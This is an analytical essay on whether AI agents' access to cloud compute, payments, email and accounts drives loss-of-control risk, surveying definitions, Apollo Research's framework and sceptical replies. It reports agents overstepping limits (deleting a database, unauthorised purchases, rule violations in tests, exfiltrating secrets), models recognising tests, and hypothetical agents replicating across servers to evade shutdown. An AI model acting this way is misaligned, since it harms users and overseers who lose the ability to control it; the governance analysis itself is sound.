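# AI Agents with Access to Compute, Payments and Online Services: Is Access the Key to Loss-of-Control Risk?

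## How AI models act through outside services, and what loss of control means

An AI agent consists of an AI model and a scaffold, the software that stores the model's instructions and memory, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. This cycle repeats until the task ends. Many of the actions go through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another, such as to start a server or make a payment. An agent with the right accounts can rent computers, spend money and send email without a person operating it.

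Loss of control usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, traces this worry to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, and attributes its revival to recent gains in what AI systems can do. Researchers disagree about how much an agent's access to money, computers and accounts affects the risk. The disagreement is partly about how agents act on the world and partly about what "loss of control" means.

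### Renting a server, step by step

A language model produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same process for OpenAI's models. Suppose a business asks an agent to put a website online, and the agent needs a cloud server, a computer in a provider's data centre that customers can rent for as long as they want. With Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the exchange can run as follows.

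1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns a structured request, which names a tool and fills in the arguments: one server, say, of a certain size, built from a certain machine image (a template that includes the operating system). Nothing has yet happened outside the conversation.
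3. The scaffold reads the request and attaches a credential, the key or token that makes a service accept it. AWS offers agents a single tool that can run any of more than 15,000 AWS operations with the customer's existing credentials.
4. AWS checks what the holder of that credential may do. According to AWS's *RunInstances*, the reference page for the operation that starts servers, the caller needs permission to use the machine image. If the request leaves out the network or firewall settings, AWS fills in defaults.
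5. AWS starts the server, logs the action and bills the account. The customer pays for what the agent uses just as if a person had made the call, as AgentNDX, a website about tools for agents, points out.
6. The scaffold passes the result back to the model, which either writes another request or finishes.

The last step leads back to the second, and the loop continues until the model returns something other than a request. No step requires a person unless the developer adds a pause for someone to approve each request before it goes out.

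Anthropic explains that a model receives a tool's description and the result of using it, but never the code behind it. An agent can therefore spend money with a key that has never appeared in the text it reads. How well this protects the key depends on the agent's other tools. A model that can run commands on a computer may be able to open a file where someone left the key.

Cloud companies present agents' use of their services as routine. When AWS (2025) previewed its service for agents, it listed starting servers and hosting a simple website among the tasks a customer might give an AI assistant. AWS (2026) made the service generally available on 6 May 2026 and advertised its permission limits and logs.

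### Capability, propensity, affordance and permission

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define terms for four conditions that must be in place before an agent can rent a server that nobody wanted.

Capability is what a model can do with suitable resources and skilful prompting. A model that can write a valid request for fifty servers has that capability even if it runs in a chat window with no tools.

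Propensity is what a model tends to do in use. If two equally able models are asked to find the cheapest server and report its price, one might report the price while the other rents the server. They would differ in propensity or, more loosely, in their motives.

An affordance is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, such as a cloud account or an email address. Without a cloud account, a model can write a request for fifty servers, but the request will not start any.

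Permission concerns what a system may do with an affordance. A credential can allow an agent to list a company's servers but not to start or delete them. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can read a social media site but may not post there. A system may also have permission to post but no connection to the site, which makes the permission useless. Coding agents write some permissions themselves. AWS reports that when developers ask these agents to build cloud infrastructure, they produce access policies "far broader than necessary".

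A system's access consists of its affordances and permissions. People can grant access on purpose, or a system can take access that nobody meant it to have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "access" more narrowly, for affordances alone, and lists permissions separately. It also adds another feature of the AI's surroundings called criticality, which is the importance of the systems the AI touches, such as a power grid or a cloud platform.

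Testing the model alone therefore leaves a good deal out. The same report contrasts a system that has access to cloud infrastructure with a customer service chatbot. The first has opportunities to create new computing resources or to copy out model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run). The chatbot has neither opportunity, though both systems could use the same model. Stix and colleagues similarly compare two military uses of AI, transliterating archive documents and helping to select targets. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system's effects depend on what it can do, which actions it may take, who uses it and what safeguards surround it.

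European rules also treat access as a source of risk. The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), groups sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances, and lists access to tools and computing power first among the affordances. Companies that sign the chapter commit to testing a model with scaffolding and tools like those it will have in use. This is difficult because a developer releases one model and thousands of customers then connect it to tools and services of their choice.

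### Two definitions of loss of control

The phrase "loss of control" had several meanings before anyone applied it to AI. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation alone, it can refer to an aircraft that leaves its flight path or to a drone that no longer responds to its remote pilot. For AI, they concentrated on two definitions. Both came from long consultations among many experts, but they differ on whether control can be regained.

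The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, published in January 2025, used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues, who worked from that earlier edition, noticed that it left unclear whether a scenario counts if people could recover control, but only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. Such scenarios count under the new wording. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the old phrase, so both versions are still in use.

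The Code of Practice describes the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition does not depend on whether they can regain it. The document mentions difficulty of reversal elsewhere, but only as one of six "contributing characteristics" of systemic risks in general. The wording matters in practice because the safety chapter determines which risks the providers that sign it have to assess and reduce. The European Commission explains that the chapter concerns only the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

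Suppose an agent ignores its instructions and rents two hundred servers overnight, and an engineer cancels its key in the morning. On a literal reading of the Code, this is a loss of control because people failed to direct the model reliably. It doesn't meet the standard in the International AI Safety Report, since they regained control within minutes at the cost of one night's server bill.

Stix and colleagues argue against the literal reading. The Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and a large server bill meets neither condition. This seems to be the better interpretation of the document as a whole, though it is hard to infer from the definition alone.

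Other definitions vary more. The definition in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes systems that operate beyond the scope their designers intended. *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, describes models that go so far beyond authorised limits that an operator can no longer prevent or contain the results.

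*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that much of this work never explains what control is. It also argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI gains it. A faulty agent with paid access that exhausts a budget and floods a service with requests could leave its owners unable to manage their own systems, even if the agent had no plan or goal.

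### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues instead started with the events that writers on the subject describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies and found 40 scenarios that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about the outcome and fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including the two above. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate the economic damage. They matched six to existing estimates and made rough calculations for the other six. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. The others include infrastructure failures, engineered pandemics and a large-scale war.

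The team placed the 12 on a graph with two axes. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence measures how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means both keeping the system from doing more and halting whatever it has already set in motion. Repairing the damage afterwards is a separate matter. From the graph they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation**: the system departs from what people intended and causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it easily.
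- **Bounded loss of control**: the event causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control**: the harm is as severe as it can be and permanent, as in human extinction.

Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into the bounded category and four into the strict one. None is a deviation.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. They started from the US government's 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that sum for inflation. In November 2025, they judged that no AI event had yet amounted to loss of control by this standard. They mention a coding agent that deleted a company's database and a shopping agent that made a purchase without asking,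 and class both as deviations.

The exact threshold seems somewhat arbitrary. The least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, roughly twenty times the threshold, so a line at $100 million or $20 billion would separate the scenarios from everyday mishaps just as well. The 2011 assessment used the $100 million line for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The team also acknowledges that extinction may be overrepresented on the graph because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

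The second axis, persistence, is a bigger problem. Stix and colleagues had no separate measure of it, so they used the same dollar estimate for both axes, which gives each scenario the same score on both. They regard the two measures as nearly equivalent for the 12 scenarios they plotted. That may well be true of pandemics and wars, but it is less obviously true of agents with cloud accounts. An agent that kept copies of itself running on cheap rented servers, moved whenever a provider shut one down, and did little damage would be very persistent but not at all severe. It would fit neither deviation, which has to be easy to contain, nor bounded loss of control, which has to cause great damage. The International AI Safety Report's definition might well cover it if hunting down the copies cost enough.

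### Why the threshold matters

The definition of loss of control determines what counts as evidence. If it includes every case in which an agent disregards an instruction and breaks something, there are real cases to study, and access looks decisive in them. The coding agent could delete the database only because it had access to it. Narrower permissions would have prevented the damage, whatever the model's abilities or motives.

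If the line is instead set at $1.4 billion, or wherever recovery becomes extremely costly, then on the November 2025 judgement there are no cases, and the argument has to rely on scenarios, laboratory tests and extrapolation. A system that could do that much damage while people tried to stop it might also be able to get round limits on its access. Stix and colleagues, who favour such limits, concede that far more advanced systems might persuade people to lift them or find a way past them. People who draw the line in different places can therefore agree on every detail of an incident and still disagree about whether it is evidence about loss of control.

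Recent work shows why the choice of definition matters. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition because it restricts the term to catastrophic risks, on the grounds that these need a different kind of response from lesser failures. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an October review, finds only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, but recommends that governments keep monitoring the component abilities that could make them possible. Small failures may be worth monitoring too. Stix and colleagues observe that control can be lost gradually and that nobody may be able to identify when it was lost, so some deviations could turn out to have been early warnings.

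A definition between the extremes is the most useful for the question of access. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system, with serious harm that is hard to stop. An agent that does limited harm and stops once someone cancels its access key has deviated, but people have not lost control of it.

People who accept this definition can still disagree about the causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. The dispute over access is largely about which of these deserves the most attention, and there are three main positions.

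- Access is the main thing to limit, because a misbehaving system can do harm only through the resources and permissions it has.
- Renting a server or paying a bill is an ordinary and simple operation that conventional software already performs, so an AI model that can do it has gained no special power.
- Capability and motives matter more than granted access, because a system that is able and inclined to escape control can obtain what nobody gave it, while a system without those traits will do little harm even with generous access.

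## The case that access is the main lever

People who want to limit access first do not need to know what an AI system wants. They start from what it can reach. Put together from several authors, the argument runs like this:

1. A system can do harm only through the actions open to it.
2. Access adds to those actions.
3. Money and computing power convert into many other resources, so a little of either can lead to a lot of access.
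4. Nobody can yet measure a system's motives well, or say how much capability is dangerous.
5. People can see, cap and withdraw access.
6. Access is therefore the main place to intervene.

Calling access the main lever implies that it matters more than other levers, but most of the premises don't make that comparison. If a system needs available actions to cause harm, and access supplies them, then limiting access is useful. But the system also needs the ability to carry out those actions, so the same argument supports limiting capability. The premise about money and computing power is useful for deciding which kinds of access to limit first.

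The case for calling access the main lever rests on two claims, that motives and capability are hard to measure and that access is easy to see and withdraw. Both claims depend on what people can do at present. Even if the argument is right today, it could be wrong in five years if measurement improves or if systems become good at getting access that nobody gave them.

### Harm needs an available action

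In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues at a laboratory of the Chinese technology company Tencent tested something close to the first premise. They gave five AI models ordinary tasks, such as sorting a mailbox or releasing software, in a simulated environment. They varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent could still see the rules that limited its authority, and whether a forbidden action would work if the agent tried it. The agent could always finish the task without breaking a rule.

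Over 1,200 runs covering every combination, the team found no violations at all where no forbidden action would work. Where one would work and the rules had dropped out of the text the model could see, the violation rate reached 55%. In ten further kinds of work it reached 62%. (The team calls every violation a loss of control, though an agent that deletes a few emails has only deviated in the sense used here.)

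The team counted a violation only when an unauthorised action changed something outside the agent, so removing every such action guaranteed the zero. It is more informative that violations also fell to zero when the team put the rules back and left the forbidden action available. In this setting, reminding the agent of its limits worked as well as removing the action.

That counts against access being the only lever, but not much against limiting access. A reminder works on an agent that follows the rules it can see, while removing the ability to take an action also works on an agent that would ignore those rules, provided it can't regain that ability.

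*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of the premise. It argues that an AI system needs three "pillars of agency" to pose the dangers it describes: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Removing any one would therefore deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. This is good support for the claim that limiting access can be enough, but equally good support for removing goals or limiting intelligence. The paper's own proposal, a system that only estimates the probability of answers to questions, greatly reduces affordances and aims to eliminate goals as well.

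### What each kind of access adds

**Computing power** lets an agent do more work at once and keep working after its owner closes their laptop. With a cloud account, it can start more copies of its scaffold on rented servers, each sending requests to the same model through the developer's API. Running copies of the model itself is harder because it requires the model weights and suitable hardware.

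**Payments** give an agent the widest range of options, because it can pay a person or another service to do what it cannot do itself. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025) lists hiring people, buying computing resources and advertising on social media among the possible uses. These could help an agent even if its goal is ordinary. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) calls getting money a "convergent instrumental goal", meaning one that helps with a wide range of other goals. It cites early evidence that some kinds of training make language models express such goals more often, but adds that expressing a wish for money is different from pursuing it.

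**Communication** lets an agent use other people's access indirectly. An agent with an email address but no bank account can ask someone in the accounts department to pay an invoice. Whether this works depends on how persuasive the agent is and how careful the recipient is, so capability matters more than it does with a payment card, which works for anyone who holds it.

**Accounts in someone's name** give an agent the trust that others place in that person. People are more likely to act on a request from a finance director's own address than on the same request from a stranger. The account may also have already passed an identity check, so the agent doesn't have to, and other services may accept it as a way to sign in.

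An agent with the **power to change running systems** can do damage without buying anything or persuading anyone, as the coding agent that deleted a company's database did. Some permissions of this kind also let an agent expand its own access. Stix and colleagues note that a system able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials can assign itself resources or raise its own privileges.

These differences affect which limits are worth having. For today's accidents, permission to delete or overwrite is probably the most dangerous to grant, since one command can do the damage. Money and computing power seem more important for loss of control in the stronger sense, because they could help a system keep operating after people start trying to stop it.

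### The same faulty goal with more access

Suppose a company that sells accounting software asks an agent to get more people to register for an online seminar. The company wants interested customers, but the agent tries to increase the number of registrations regardless of who registers.

Suppose an AI agent that can only produce text writes an advertisement promising every participant a free laptop. The marketing manager reads the draft, notices that there are no laptops, and deletes it. If she posts it anyway, the advertisement causes harm, but only because a person acted on it.

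With access to the company's email account, the same model sends the offer to 40,000 customers before she has read it. When some of them write back to ask about the laptop, it replies that the offer is real. The company can cancel the agent's access within minutes, but it cannot unsend the messages and has to explain itself to its customers.

If the agent also has a cloud account and a payment card, it can raise the number in other ways. It can rent servers to run programs that register invented people, pay freelancers to sign up under several names, and buy advertisements for the laptops. To stop all this, the company has to block the card, cancel the cloud key, shut down each server, withdraw the advertisements and contact the freelancers. Cancelling the key alone would leave the existing servers running.

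The model and its goal stay the same throughout, but the harm grows, and so does the number of separate things people must stop. Even the last version is a deviation, since a few employees could clear it up in a day or so. A larger budget and a slower response would make it worse.

An example like this cannot show that access matters most, because it varies only access. If the agent kept its email, servers and card but its goal were changed to finding interested customers, most of the harm would disappear. A model too weak to rent a server would also not have got that far.

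### Why Apollo sets capabilities and motives aside

The claim that access is the main lever, and not just a useful one, requires a reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research give the most developed one. They accept that a framework built on capabilities and propensities would be "intuitive and ideal", but set it aside for now because researchers have not settled three matters.

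- **Which capabilities and propensities a system needs to cause loss of control.** Stix and colleagues compared the lists that accompany the two leading definitions. Both include deception and autonomous replication, meaning that a system gets copies of itself running elsewhere and keeps them going without help. But the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* adds persuasion and offensive hacking, while the EU's Code of Practice includes items that are closer to behaviours, such as resisting changes to a system's goals.
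- **What each capability consists of.** Even where both lists name autonomous replication, researchers disagree about whether the risk strictly requires a system to be able to copy itself.
- **Where the dangerous thresholds lie.** Anthropic's 2025 policy put one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's looked at whether AI had substantially accelerated AI development. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

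The last problem is worse when abilities combine, because a system might fall below every separate threshold and still be dangerous. Stix and colleagues found no agreement on how to account for this.

The more recent *Singapore Consensus 2026 Digital* (2026), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, supports them on measurement. It says that the science of evaluating capabilities and propensities is not fully mature, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. The document also lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the things researchers still have to develop.

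Motives are also hard to assess because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The same document describes Apollo's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. The model said so often that it seemed to be in a test that Apollo concluded the results could not give reliable evidence of whether its aims matched what people intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release.

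All this makes a strong case against relying on capability tests alone, but a weaker one for relying on access instead. Without knowing what a model can do, nobody can know exactly how much access is safe to give it. Granting little access by default may be sensible, but it doesn't remove that uncertainty.

### The questions Apollo asks

Stix and colleagues propose an alternative with three parts: deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context is the environment a system works in and the job it does there. They ask whether the context is high-stakes, which depends on how severe the effects of a malfunction would be and whether failures could spread through connected systems before people had time to respond. Their main examples of high-stakes contexts are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. In a few cases, such as direct control of nuclear weapons,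 they would rule out deployment whatever the benefits and safeguards.

For each affordance, they recommend three checks:

1. Does the system need it for the intended task?
2. What actions could it enable, what could go wrong with each, and how far can permissions narrow them?
3. Could a more advanced system manipulate users into granting further affordances?

For permissions, they apply the security rule of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. They also ask whether the benefit of a permission outweighs the oversight people lose by granting it. For example, a system permitted to run any code on a machine can do so without its user knowing.

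The worked example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. Its proposed affordances are email, read access to a calendar, the internet and the user's files. Its permissions cover reading, sending and deleting messages and downloading attachments. Internet access and permission to delete messages fail the first check because the assistant needs neither. The user can supply the information it needs to answer email, and archiving clears the inbox just as well as deleting and can be reversed.

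The assistant can keep the rest of its access, but with tighter limits. With file access, it could send out a confidential document, so the user could limit the assistant to one folder or approve each message before it goes. The calendar could show only which hours are free. The user could allow only certain types of attachment, or none. Stix and colleagues would repeat the exercise whenever the risks change, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

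Stix and colleagues' checklist includes questions about which undesirable behaviours an affordance would unlock "given the AI system capabilities", and whether the system is capable enough to manipulate its users. Somebody therefore still has to judge capability, if only roughly. Stix and colleagues say that they "largely" sidestep this problem, which is about right. A company doesn't have to test the model to decide that an email assistant has no need to delete messages, but deciding how much to trust a user's approval of each message is harder if the model might be very persuasive.

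They call their approach "complementary" to work on capabilities and propensities, and concede that much more advanced systems might get around the limits. They argue that access is the best thing to act on now, but they do not show that it contributes more to the risk than capability or motives do.

### What people can cap and withdraw

Access has a practical advantage over motives because people can quantify and list it. They can withdraw some kinds of access more completely than others.

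| Kind of access | Ways to cap it | What can remain after withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Number and size of servers, hours of use | Servers already running, data copied elsewhere |
| Payments | Amount per purchase or month, approved sellers | Money spent, orders placed, people hired |
| Communication | Number of messages, approved recipients | Messages people have read and acted on |
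| Accounts in someone's name | List of services, no opening of new accounts | Commitments made in that name, other accounts opened with it |
| Power to change running systems | Read-only access, approval before deletion | Lost or altered data, unless there is a backup |

A cap limits harm in advance, so it is more useful than the ability to withdraw access later. Withdrawal prevents new actions but does not reverse old ones, and it helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. Spending caps are perhaps the clearest example. Denton recalls a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent bought a dozen eggs for $31 without asking him. A $20 limit would have blocked the purchase without anyone having to work out why the agent tried to make it.

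### Denton's case for financial access

Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, made his argument on Bank Underground, the Bank's staff blog. Posts there do not necessarily reflect the Bank's views. His argument borrows from the debate over the chips used to train AI models.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms because of four properties. It is detectable because training a large model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable because chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold. It is also quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated, since a few firms control key steps.

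These properties apply less well to an agent that rents a server. Sastry and colleagues wrote about industrial-scale computing, and they recommend excluding small-scale use from regulation, partly to protect privacy. A few ordinary cloud servers would not use enough electricity to stand out. A cloud provider can see and close a customer's account, but that is a different kind of control from restricting the sale of advanced chips.

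Denton finds the same four properties in financial access. People can measure and cap payments. Payments pass through a fairly small number of banks, card networks and payment companies, which makes them concentrated. Those institutions can observe and block transactions, which makes the activity detectable and excludable. Denton draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who call these two powers the "panopticon" and "chokepoint" effects. Sanctions and anti-money-laundering rules already depend on both.

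The AI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" for changes that make a trained model much more capable without much extra computing power, such as better prompts or access to tools. Denton treats financial access as a tool of this kind that people can take back. His policy of "reversible unhobbling" would let agents have money under conditions, and relax those conditions if the fears prove exaggerated. The conditions might include registering the wallets that agents control, capping the value or number of payments, restricting what the money is for, flagging unusual transactions and preparing powers to cut off agents in dangerous situations.

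Human customers would keep their current freedom in this two-tier system. Denton thinks enforcement can be imperfect as long as it is central enough to hinder unwanted behaviour. He accepts that agents could hold cryptocurrency, but replies that most hiring and purchasing still goes through the regulated system, and that exchanges between crypto and ordinary money are also chokepoints. It is a separate question whether such controls would work against an agent using its owner's card.

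His boldest claim is that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", at least in today's economy. If so, withdrawing that access could serve as a kill switch. But the claim seems too strong. An agent with permission to change a power company's control systems could do enormous damage without spending anything, and one with a popular social media account could reach millions of people for free. An agent might also use servers that its owner has already paid for.

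The claim is more plausible if "act" means buying, hiring and keeping an operation going over time. A system that had to pay its own bills would depend on money in this way. So Denton gives a good reason to control payments, and some reason to think that money is the easiest to control of the resources that can be exchanged for others. He does not show that controlling money would substitute for controlling the other kinds of access.

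### Access alongside other limits

Other researchers support parts of the argument without putting access first. Chan and colleagues identify four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination: how far it works out its own way to reach a goal, how much it affects the world without a person in between, how far it acts as if it had a particular objective, and how far ahead it plans. The second is the closest to access. Their example of a limited environment is that of a factory robot, which may run for long periods without an operator but affects only the product in front of it.

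They also warn that access can be risky even when each action looks harmless, because small automated decisions can add up to damage that is lasting and hard to repair. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed to higher rents across the United States. A cap on each transaction would not prevent such harm, though a cap on the total might. They suggest barring the most agentic systems from certain sectors, including energy, finance, health care and the military. This resembles Apollo's advice on high-stakes contexts, except that the bar depends on how agentic a system is, which someone would have to measure first.

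*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) argues that as agents become more capable and people grant them broader access to tools, their actions become harder in practice to monitor, understand and correct. If so, wide access both lets an agent do more and makes people less likely to notice problems in time. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest separating reasoning from execution, so that a capable system can recommend an action but has no authority to carry it out. They add that this depends on reviewers who can assess the recommendation, and that narrow permissions alone do not establish that a system is safe.

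*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agentic products, found that nine of 35 participants managed risk by controlling which data their agents could read and which tools they could use. Some gave the agent the same data permissions as the person using it. Others gave agents easier or narrower problems, which limits the task as well as the access.

Tightly limiting an agent's access makes it less able to cause harm, but also far less general-purpose. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with other organisations, recommends a locked-down scope for jobs such as answering standard customer questions or processing insurance claims. A claims processor loses little under such limits. But a company that wants an agent to run its cloud systems has to let it start servers and change settings, so even with least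 privilege the agent has a great deal of power.

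## The objection that these actions are ordinary and simple

An agent's requests to a cloud company look much like those of any other program. Companies have long used software that starts extra servers when traffic rises and shuts them down at night, and nobody calls this a loss of control. On this view, it makes little difference if an AI model sends the requests instead.

The objection combines three claims, and some could be true while others are false:

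1. Each action is a short request that public documentation explains.
2. A fixed script could already send the same request, so the model adds no new power.
3. The account limits the harm, and ordinary security practice can handle what remains.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest defence of the outlook behind these claims in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their category of normal technology includes powerful ones such as electricity and the internet. They would not accept all three claims as they stand, and they give one of the best replies to the first.

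### Short requests that add up

Almost every call an agent makes is indeed ordinary, so the case for limiting access would be weak if it depended on finding an alarming request.

Ordinary actions can still combine to do something that none of them does alone. Suppose an agent has to find out why a sales report loads slowly. It copies the customer table into a storage folder, makes the folder public so that an outside testing service can read it, and runs the test. Engineers do each of these things every day, but in this sequence they publish the company's customer list.

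Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, lists this as "composition and chaining" among the main risks of cloud agents. Goel, who works at Microsoft, also ran a small experiment on an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent could read and write files, run commands, send web requests and start a pipeline (a series of automated steps for building and releasing software). In the chaining test, pipeline scripts sent secrets out of the system in all ten runs without safeguards. Goel designed the test to bring out the problem, so the result shows that the failure can happen but is weak evidence of how often it happens in practice.

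Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about deliberate misuse. Their example is an attacker who uses AI to break into a company by email. The attacker scans social media profiles, picks out employees who have posted personal details, writes each of them a tailored message and then uses the passwords they give away. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these tasks is malicious in itself. That is hard to accept for using the passwords, but a marketing department might do the other three. If a model receives only the request for a persuasive email, it has no information that distinguishes marketing from fraud, because the plan is in the attacker's code. They conclude that the main defences belong outside the model, for instance in email filters and web browsers.

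Their reasoning needs some adjustment when one agent does the whole job. The model then chooses the steps itself and usually has the earlier ones in its input, so it may be able to recognise a harmful plan. The outside services still cannot, because a cloud company sees only a request for a server and a payment company sees only a payment.

### Whether long chains work

A sceptic can accept all this and reply that agents usually fail at long sequences. Simple arithmetic supports the reply. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a chain of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

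| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right would finish a 50-step job only about 8% of the time. That failure rate is less reassuring if agents are improving, because raising per-step accuracy to 99.9% would raise the success rate on the same job to about 95%.

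The calculation also assumes that a failed step ends the attempt, but agents can often try again. If an agent with 95% success per step notices every failure and repeats the failed step once, its success per step rises to 99.75%, and it finishes the 50-step job 88% of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, it finishes 26% of the time. A rejected request is easy to notice because the service returns an error. An accepted request that does the wrong thing, such as starting a server in the wrong country, is harder to notice. Some mistakes can't be undone, even if the agent notices them immediately.

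Failures also tend to cluster. An agent might get every step right on 95% of its jobs and every step wrong on the other 5% because it misread the instructions. Its average success rate per step would be 95%, and it would finish 95% of its 50-step jobs, compared with about 8% if each step failed independently. Retrying the failed jobs would not help, since the agent would repeat the same misreading. Real agents presumably fall between these extremes, so the average success rate per step is a poor guide to their performance on long jobs.

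It is better to measure performance on long jobs directly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reports METR's results for GPT-5. The model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take 25 minutes.

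If GPT-5 had made fatal errors at a constant rate, 80% success at 25 minutes would imply 50% success at about 78 minutes. METR's 50% figure was almost an hour longer. The model may have recovered from some of its mistakes, but differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could also explain the gap.

Another forum user argued that the 25-minute figure was strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential growth in *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI progress. But the figure soon went out of date. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, 25 minutes would have grown about thirteenfold, to five or six hours, in the fifteen months after GPT-5's release.

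In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. It also occasionally misread subtle instructions, and METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. METR (2026) later found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

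Models do much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the research group expects of an employee. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents produced.

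This gap offers only limited reassurance about access, because renting servers and paying bills are relatively easy to verify. It is easy to check whether a server responds or a payment goes through. Running a profitable business for a year would take much more judgement, so the sceptic has better grounds to doubt that an agent could do it.

An unreliable agent is not necessarily safe. An agent that fails at step 40 has already carried out 39 steps, and the servers it rented may still be running. Many agents can also attempt the same task. If each has an 8% chance of success and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 succeeds is about 92%. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes a long chain of actions, involving hundreds of OpenAI agents, that ended in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

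For everyday users, reliability may matter more than peak ability. Narayanan and Kapoor blame a "capability-reliability gap" for the slow progress of useful agents. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) notes that they are among the researchers who propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy. This proposal is also useful for safety, provided the measure includes what an agent leaves behind when it fails.

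### What an agent does that a script does not

The second claim is right about permissions. With a valid credential, an agent and a script can use the same operations at a cloud company. Anyone with a log of an agent's requests could also write a script that repeats them exactly, so in that sense a script could do anything an agent does.

But a programmer who writes a script has to decide in advance what it will do in each situation, and the script usually stops with an error when something else comes up. An agent works out a next step in situations that nobody planned for. People pay for agents largely because of this ability, and it also creates the new risk.

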